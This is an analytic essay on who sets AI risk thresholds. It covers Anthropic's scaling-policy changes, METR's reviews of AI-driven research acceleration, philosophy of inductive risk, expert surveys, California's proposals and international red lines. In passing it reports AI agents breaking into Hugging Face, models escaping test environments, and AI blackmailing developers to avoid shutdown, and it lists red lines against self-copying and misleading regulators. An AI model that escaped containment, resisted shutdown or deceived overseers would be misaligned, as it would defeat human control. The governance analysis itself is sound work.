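Since version 3.1, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has used a simpler example. If computing power grows 3-fold and algorithms improve 3-fold in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, and because each year's growth multiplies the last, the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. An 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate (ln 18 / ln 9).

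The policy also distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose AI helps researchers make two years of algorithmic progress in one, a 9-fold gain instead of 3-fold, while computing power still grows 3-fold. The total gain is 27-fold, or 1.5 times the normal rate of progress. Doubling the rate would take an 81-fold gain, so algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, three times their old pace. A company could therefore hand much of its research to AI and remain below the threshold.

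Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, made the threshold harder to cross. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed from 9-fold to 3-fold a year, and AI brings it back up to 9-fold. One year then brings as much progress as two would without AI, which meets the speed test in version 3.1. The same case fails the test in version 3.4 because progress is no faster than it used to be. Version 3.4 also requires that further acceleration seem "likely", whereas version 3.1 required only that the trend "could" lead to it.

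Anthropic explains that a steady overall rate of progress gives no strong reason to expect runaway acceleration, which is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose. But in the example, AI would be responsible for half the company's progress, and its work would be just as hard to supervise whether or not overall progress was speeding up.

A less noticeable change shifted the burden of proof. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a threshold as crossed if it couldn't show otherwise. Since version 3.0, the AI-research threshold is crossed if "we determine" that it is, so the policy no longer requires extra safeguards when the evidence is unclear.

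### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review if the Trust asks for one, or if a Risk Report both covers a model that has crossed the AI-research threshold and contains redactions that would prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The company began seeking reviews before it considered that threshold crossed. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed what the first report said about automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. METR criticised the sample size and question framing of a staff survey on AI use, which was part of the evidence, and thought the results showed little about the overall risk.

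The second report appeared in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, explains that Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models now did too well on its best tests for the results to be informative. The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse.

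Published reports can also leave things out. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

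METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Version 3.4, with its stricter wording, had taken effect a week before that date.

### November 2026: the threshold is met

On the same day, METR published a larger study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

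METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement, an index combining many benchmarks, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In the policy's example, a normal year brings a 9-fold gain. On that scale, 1.9 times the earlier rate corresponds to a 65-fold gain in a year, and the confidence interval runs from 27-fold to about 470-fold. The 81-fold threshold is well inside that interval.

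The estimate also depends on the method and on which models are included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who can test only public models would therefore have seen less acceleration.

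METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. If progress is now twice the old pace, then without AI it would be 1.2 times the old pace. The current pace is about 1.7 times what it would be without AI, so by this rough arithmetic Anthropic had not yet met version 3.4's condition, which would require 2.4 times the old pace. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the study and the policy and thought the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. The evidence was compatible with both views, and under version 2.2 that would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed.

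METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate concern if faster AI development is the danger, but the redactions meant that the public could check only part of the case and had to rely on METR's judgement for the rest.

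Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies when the company observes "or expects" a doubled rate. Declaring early is the cautious choice because safeguards take time to build, but it also let Anthropic announce that it had met the threshold without conceding that METR might have been right about the July models.

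The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop training or deploying any model. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed security against state-level attackers before training or deploying a model that reached this threshold. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's own plans at this level are to pursue security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish the results. Its commitment to delay when it is clearly ahead was also unlikely to apply, because OpenAI had released Astra in September.

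The crossing should at least make outside review compulsory for heavily redacted Risk Reports. The next report is due by mid-February 2027. However, unless the Trust asks for a review, the policy requires one only for reports on models that have crossed the threshold, and the filing relied on models Anthropic expected to build. The company could therefore argue that none of its current models counts, though that would be strange after it voluntarily invited METR in.

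### Broken promise or honest correction?

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026) reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. They accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

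Whether dropping the commitments broke a promise depends partly on how firm they were. Karnofsky describes them as implied, and says he never saw a voluntary pause as a main goal of such policies. He wanted the policies to push companies towards better safeguards and to give regulators something to copy, and he wishes the original policy had not looked so much like a unilateral commitment. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document and kept some form of exception in it.

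This defence is only partly convincing. Version 2.2 explicitly included the pause for the ASL-3 security standard. The exception applied when a competitor was dangerously careless, and Anthropic did not claim in February that this had happened. Williams and Freund think the company gave the impression that its commitment was binding and failed to correct that impression. They were less troubled than other critics by the loss of the pause, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

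They see more value in what replaced it. Risk Reports cover internal models, which can be dangerous before any customer uses them, and no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in as structured a way. The public list of safety goals also makes it easier to see whether Anthropic is making progress. They first reacted negatively to the new policy but came to view it more favourably. They expected its effect to depend on how Anthropic applied it and whether other companies used it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

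The November declaration is weak evidence for Anthropic's claim that it can be more candid when candour doesn't trigger a pause. It is weak because the company made the declaration only after METR had published its findings, and because in August its public account was more reassuring than its private one.

The new policy addresses self-grading less well than the other criticisms. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges whether it has met them and decides what to redact. METR's reviews reduce the problem, and the Trust can now demand a review and must approve the reviewers. But reviewers can only comment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision, even if a reviewer finds that a report doesn't support its conclusion.

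Mowshowitz makes a related complaint in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thinks the August report concedes versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. He also finds it odd that the main threats exclude cyberattacks, which OpenAI treats as one of the most serious dangers.

Williams and Freund suggest commitments that Anthropic could make regardless of what its competitors do. It could guarantee minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or require board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. They also think a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation, since only a rule that binds its competitors would solve the problem.

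## Is setting a threshold a technical or a political decision?

METR could not determine whether Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. Better data might answer that question. Until then, someone has to decide whether to act as if the company has crossed a threshold, and the answer depends on which mistake would be worse. Since the 1950s, philosophers have argued about whether such decisions belong to the scientists who produce the evidence or to the people who use it.

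### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their scientific work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists who accept one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner held that how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves.

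Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the idea to animal studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Toxicologists compare tumours in exposed and unexposed animals, and the significance level they choose determines how large a difference must be before they attribute it to the chemical.

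Suppose they give each chemical to 50 rats and compare these with 50 others, and that 10% of rats develop tumours anyway. They test 100 harmless chemicals and 100 that raise the tumour rate to 25%. By the usual approximation, a one-sided test gives these results:

| Significance level | Harmless chemicals wrongly condemned | Harmful chemicals missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 24 |
| 5% | 5 | 37 |
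| 1% | 1 | 64 |

Lowering the level from 5% to 1% avoids condemning four harmless chemicals but misses 27 more harmful ones. That is an improvement only for someone who thinks condemning one harmless chemical is as bad as missing almost seven harmful ones. Using more rats would reduce both kinds of error, but the toxicologists would still have to choose a level. Following convention is also a choice, since there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels, in the words of a statistics textbook that Rudner quotes.

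Douglas argues that values have an indirect role in science, which is to help determine how much evidence to require when a mistake would hurt someone. Values are not evidence themselves, so a manufacturer's wish for its chemical to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is. She finds the indirect role throughout a study, including in the choice of method, the classification of data and the interpretation of results. Amsterdam's investigators, for example, had to decide which welfare applications contained real faults before anyone could count Smart Check's errors. Mansfield made a similar judgement when he gave the NeoFace software the benefit of the doubt on bias.

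### Can experts report the probabilities and stop there?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. One advantage is that the same probability can inform many decisions. A 10% chance that an emergency call is life-threatening may justify sending an ambulance when ten crews are free, but not when only one is. The person who estimated the 10% can't know which situation the dispatcher will face.

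This division of labour often works. The National Physical Laboratory measured how often the police's face-matching software erred at each of five thresholds, without having to judge how bad a wrongful investigation is. Police chiefs could then use the figures to choose a threshold. Their choice was controversial, but it was separate from the measurements.

Rudner anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and so still makes a value judgement. This seems hasty, because a forecaster can give 10% as a best estimate, or a range of 5% to 20%, without having decided that the evidence is good enough to act on. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, the philosopher Katie Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise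 governments. Her case rests partly on the form in which advisers have to communicate their results.

The UK government's risk toolkit sorts likelihoods into bands, the lowest of which stops at 5%. An analyst who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is somewhere between 3% and 8% has to choose between that band, which gives a total score of 5, and the next one up, which gives 10. Because the form requires a single band, the analyst has to consider whether it would be worse to alarm the board needlessly or to reassure it wrongly.

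Douglas has a more general answer to Jeffrey. By the time a probability reaches a minister, scientists have chosen methods, discarded doubtful data and filled gaps with assumptions. A minister who doesn't know about those choices cannot weigh their risks. People also treat what scientists say as authoritative and act on it. Douglas thinks scientists who ignore the foreseeable results of being wrong are claiming an exemption from ordinary moral responsibility.

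Jeffrey's supporters can respond that scientists should aim for accuracy, disclose their assumptions and show how the answer changes under different ones. A separate decision analysis can then weigh the consequences openly. This is good practice, and it deals with the few assumptions that matter most, but a large study also involves hundreds of small judgements, too many for a minister to read about. Experts can therefore leave the main decision to others, but their values will still have some influence on the numbers.

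### The Red Book

American regulators adopted a version of Jeffrey's division. After disputes over how federal agencies regulated suspected carcinogens, a committee of the US National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. It distinguished risk assessment (estimating the danger) from risk management (deciding what to do about it).

Under this scheme, risk assessors ask whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm varies with the dose, how much of the substance people are exposed to, and what overall risk follows. Risk managers then compare the possible responses, considering costs, technology and politics. Separating the two jobs was meant to stop officials from adjusting the science to fit a decision they had already made, and to let the public see which part of a decision rested on evidence.

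The committee thought that risk assessment could not be free of policy. Suppose that a very high dose of a chemical gives 10% of rats cancer, and people receive a ten-thousandth of that dose. If risk is proportional to dose, one person in 100,000 will get cancer from the chemical. If the body can deal with small doses, nobody will. An experiment to tell which is true would need millions of animals, so assessors have to choose an assumption. The committee wanted agencies to write guidelines for such assumptions in advance and apply them consistently. It opposed moving assessors into a separate organisation, partly because they need to know what questions the managers have to answer.

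Douglas's argument counts against a strict version of this distinction, because an assessment includes judgements about which errors to tolerate. Another National Research Council committee made a more practical criticism in *Understanding Risk* (1996). If the people affected join only after the assessment, experts have already decided which harms to study. A precise estimate of deaths is little help to residents who mainly fear losing their homes. The committee recommended involving them from the start and alternating between analysis and discussion.

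Domino and Weedon (2026) make the same criticism of AI companies in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, arguing that what companies present as objective risk reflects choices about "what to name, measure, and address". Their example is OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Much of the discussion located the danger in the model, although an independent investigation had described human design decisions that contributed to the break-in. A company that lists only dangerous model capabilities will look for safeguards in the model, and may overlook who approved the experiment or who should compensate the victims. This is a fair criticism of what companies choose to measure, but it doesn't mean they measure the listed capabilities badly.

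### The case for experts and the case for the public

Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, argued for relying on experts in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He described a lawsuit over the last stage of a toxic waste cleanup. The site was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil safely on 70 days a year, and spending another $9.3 million would have raised that to 245 days. But the site was a swamp, so no children were eating the soil. Breyer thought public alarm, legislators' reactions to it and scientific uncertainty reinforced one another, so that agencies spent heavily on small risks and neglected larger ones. He proposed a small group of experienced officials, protected from political pressure, to set priorities across agencies.

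Consistency is the best part of this argument. If one agency spends $100 million to prevent a death and another refuses to spend $1 million, moving money between them would save lives without raising total spending. Experts are also more likely to know what a given amount of evidence can show. Few voters would guess that it could take 11 billion miles of driving to show that a self-driving car is 20% safer than a human driver. And developers can't plan well around a limit that officials rewrite after every frightening news story.

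However, knowing how likely a harm is does not give anyone the right to impose that risk on others. Suppose a company would earn $5 billion by releasing a model that might cause a disaster costing the rest of the world $1 trillion. If the company had to pay for all the damage, it would break even when the chance of disaster was 0.5%. If it could lose no more than the $200 billion it is worth, it would break even at 2.5%. It would therefore accept five times as much risk, even if everyone agreed on the probability.

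A neutral expert's cost-benefit analysis would correct that error but would not account for who bears the risk. At a 0.1% chance of disaster, the expected damage is $1 billion and the company's gain is $5 billion, so the release appears worthwhile. But the people who might suffer the disaster don't receive the $5 billion, and nobody has asked them whether they accept the risk. Unlike drivers of dangerous cars, who at least chose to drive, the people in Britain's custody database did not choose to be searched. Amsterdam's welfare recipients objected to Smart Check through a council whose advice the city could reject.

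A public vote can still impose risks on people who didn't consent to them. A city where most people own cars could vote for a rule that makes driving safer and walking more dangerous. A good procedure would need to protect the outvoted minority as well as count votes. A reasonable division of work would let experts estimate the risks and their uncertainty, and let accountable institutions decide how much risk to impose, on whom and with what compensation. The public can delegate detailed limits to specialists, as the EU does with standards bodies, but someone the public can remove from office should be able to change those limits.

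### What experts think about who should decide

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should set AI thresholds. The researchers came from the research group GovAI, the University of Oxford and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 people, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were other AI researchers. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

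| Who should set thresholds? | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |

The first of these scores was the lowest in the survey. Participants also strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). Frontier companies nevertheless choose most of their own thresholds, and California's SB 53 still allows them to.

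Participants preferred panels that would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people. This answer is easy to agree with because it excludes nobody, but it leaves open who appoints the panel, whether the members vote, and what happens if the company representatives refuse to accept a limit. When asked whose views should contribute, participants rated academic and research institutions 1.43, the people most affected 1.04 and the general public 0.66. Some doubted that members of the public know enough to contribute usefully. More than a quarter of those who gave their sector were academics, which may have raised the score for academic institutions.

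Participants thought that thresholds should be justified (1.42), but didn't clearly favour any one way of justifying a risk threshold. Expert opinion scored 0.63, limits from other industries 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis 0.59. Starr's method of inferring acceptable risk from everyday behaviour scored −0.02. Participants were neutral on whether a model that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically be barred from release (0.00), mainly because risk estimates are unreliable, but they wanted companies to investigate such a model further before deploying it (1.49).

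Respondents from the private sector were less keen on outside scrutiny. They gave a score of 0.5 to telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, while everyone else gave it 1.33. They were roughly neutral on deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which the others favoured. Only about a fifth of the respondents who gave their sector came from private companies, so these differences are less certain than the overall results.

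The survey is useful evidence of what AI policy specialists thought in late 2024, but not of worldwide opinion. Nearly a third of respondents who gave their country lived in the United States, and another 30% lived in Britain or France. All questions were optional, and fewer than 130 people answered the ones on who should set thresholds. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and that asking 98 questions about thresholds may have implied that they are.

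### Asking the public

The same researchers ran a public consultation on the OECD's AI website, which drew 45 participants. The participants were not typical members of the public. They recommended 79 publications and other resources, including 37 academic papers, and at least three had also taken the expert survey. Twelve stressed the importance of expert assessment in setting thresholds, and eight stressed that of public consultation.

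Other projects have asked more typical citizens slightly different questions. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules they supported. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own rules and did about as well on language and mathematics. The participants chose rules for the model's behavior but did not decide how often it could fail.

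Citizens' juries come closer to asking people how much error they would tolerate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two English juries of 18 people each, who heard from experts over five days and considered whether they would accept less accurate AI to get better explanations. They generally preferred accuracy in two medical cases, diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys for transplant. In recruitment and criminal justice, they thought explanations were at least as important as accuracy. So ordinary people can make such trade-offs when they have time to learn, and their answers depend on what the AI is used for. This is a reason not to set a single tolerance for all uses of AI, although 36 jurors can't represent a country.

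Neither project produced a tolerable probability of harm. The Chinese survey on self-driving cars did, because it asked about specific levels of risk. A similar survey about frontier AI would have to ask about much smaller probabilities. A 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe each year is about the same as a 1-in-100 chance over a century, yet people might accept the first and reject the second. Researchers could present both and let respondents reconsider. The result would still be too imprecise to use as a limit, but it might show whether the public would tolerate something like 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. No company's framework now includes even a rough estimate of this kind.

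### California wants the state to set the standards

On 18 November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that would take some of these decisions away from companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

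With such a cap, the state could decide how far AI may take over AI research, which Anthropic has so far decided for itself.

Newsom argues that the federal government has left AI companies to regulate themselves, which he compares to letting "the fox guard the henhouse". He also cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. His position has changed since 2024, when he vetoed a bill with similar provisions, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the executive order behind the recommendations revived the bill's idea of a "kill switch". The new baseline standards would meet at least the first objection, because they would apply to every developer.

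One argument against them is cost, since repeated independent tests are harder for a small company to afford than for OpenAI. Another is jurisdiction, since a Californian cap on self-improvement would affect customers across the world who can't vote in California, and developers could move the work elsewhere. If many states wrote different standards, companies might have to follow the strictest or build several versions. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum, which would reduce the inconsistency but not remove it.

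Government officials would also need enough expertise to set sensible standards. The state consulted four outside specialists, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. It has recently passed laws on independent organisations that check AI systems and on a register of AI auditors. This resembles the division of labour in nuclear regulation, where specialists examine the evidence and a public body sets the limits.

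None of the recommendations is law yet. Safety advocates have backed them, and Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators will then have to decide what the baseline standards contain, including how much risk an emergency shutdown should prevent.

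### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In California a government wants stricter limits than companies have accepted, but in Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, the company wanted the stricter limits. Anthropic allowed the department to use Claude but set two red lines in its contracts, against "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

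Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from the later court opinion. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept a contract term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

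The department argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might restrict its software during an operation. An official cited Anthropic's ability to alter the model and its safeguards, and an occasion when an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that the incident was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had refused the contract term because it was concerned that the military could use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones.

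Two federal courts have ruled on separate designations of Anthropic under different laws. In August a judge in California set one aside as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the relevant law covers a supplier that might change its product to deny a function, whatever its motive. It accepted that Anthropic probably had noble intentions, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

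Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for deliberate subversion, not for a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product. She warned that, on the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic must accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant a rehearing. The designation remains in force meanwhile.

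The courts have ruled on the government's powers over its suppliers, but not on who should decide whether AI may control weapons. There is a good democratic argument for the department's position, which is that its "all lawful uses" standard leaves the red lines to Congress and the courts. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a company that can veto military uses has power over national defence that nobody elected it to have.

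The argument is weaker where legislators have never considered a particular use, because the law then permits it by default. Democratic authority over the armed forces also does not require every company to sell to the military on the military's terms. The department could have bought a different model without declaring Anthropic a risk. If governments punish a supplier for setting stricter limits than the law requires, they give its competitors a reason not to adopt such limits. Anyone who wants governments to set AI limits therefore has to specify whether those limits are a minimum, which companies may exceed, or the only ones allowed.

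### International red lines

National limits can't bind developers in other countries, so some officials and scientists want international red lines. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, urged countries that host AI development or are part of its supply chains to agree on such red lines. He said AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

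Chinese and Western scientists proposed five red lines at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. In Schuett and colleagues' summary, each red line contains at least one term that someone would have to define before testing a model.

| What no AI system should do or be able to do | What a test would have to define |
|---|---|
| Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | Whether one general approval covers many later steps |
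| Unduly increase its power and influence | When an increase is undue |
| Substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction | How much help is substantial |
| Autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious losses | What size of loss is serious |
| Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about these dangers | How often is consistently |

OpenAI's Astra shows what can happen when no one enforces a line. Its Critical rating for cyberattacks suggests it could cause serious losses by itself. It therefore seems to have crossed the scientists' fourth line, which concerns what a system is able to do, regardless of safeguards. OpenAI released it with restrictions. The company had never agreed to the scientists' line, and no authority could have enforced it.

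The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (a score of 1.56). They also agreed that thresholds should be enforceable (1.46) and that a company should pause development when its model crosses a red line (1.27). But if the company itself determines whether its model has crossed the line, the pause depends on the company being reliable.

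Rules can be useful even when they are not enforced. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it, which supports the sceptics. But the Soviet government had to hide and deny the programme, which would have been unnecessary if such weapons had been considered legitimate. A red line for AI could similarly make it harder for a company to announce a forbidden capability as a product feature, though it would do much less to stop a company willing to keep the capability secret.

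Even if governments agreed on a test, they would still face a political choice. If a model fails to copy itself in 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. Governments would have to decide whether a 3% success rate counts as being able to copy itself, and whether the developer must prove that the rate is lower or inspectors must prove that it is higher. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts with no successes, and a developer whose competitors face no such test would have reason to object to the delay.
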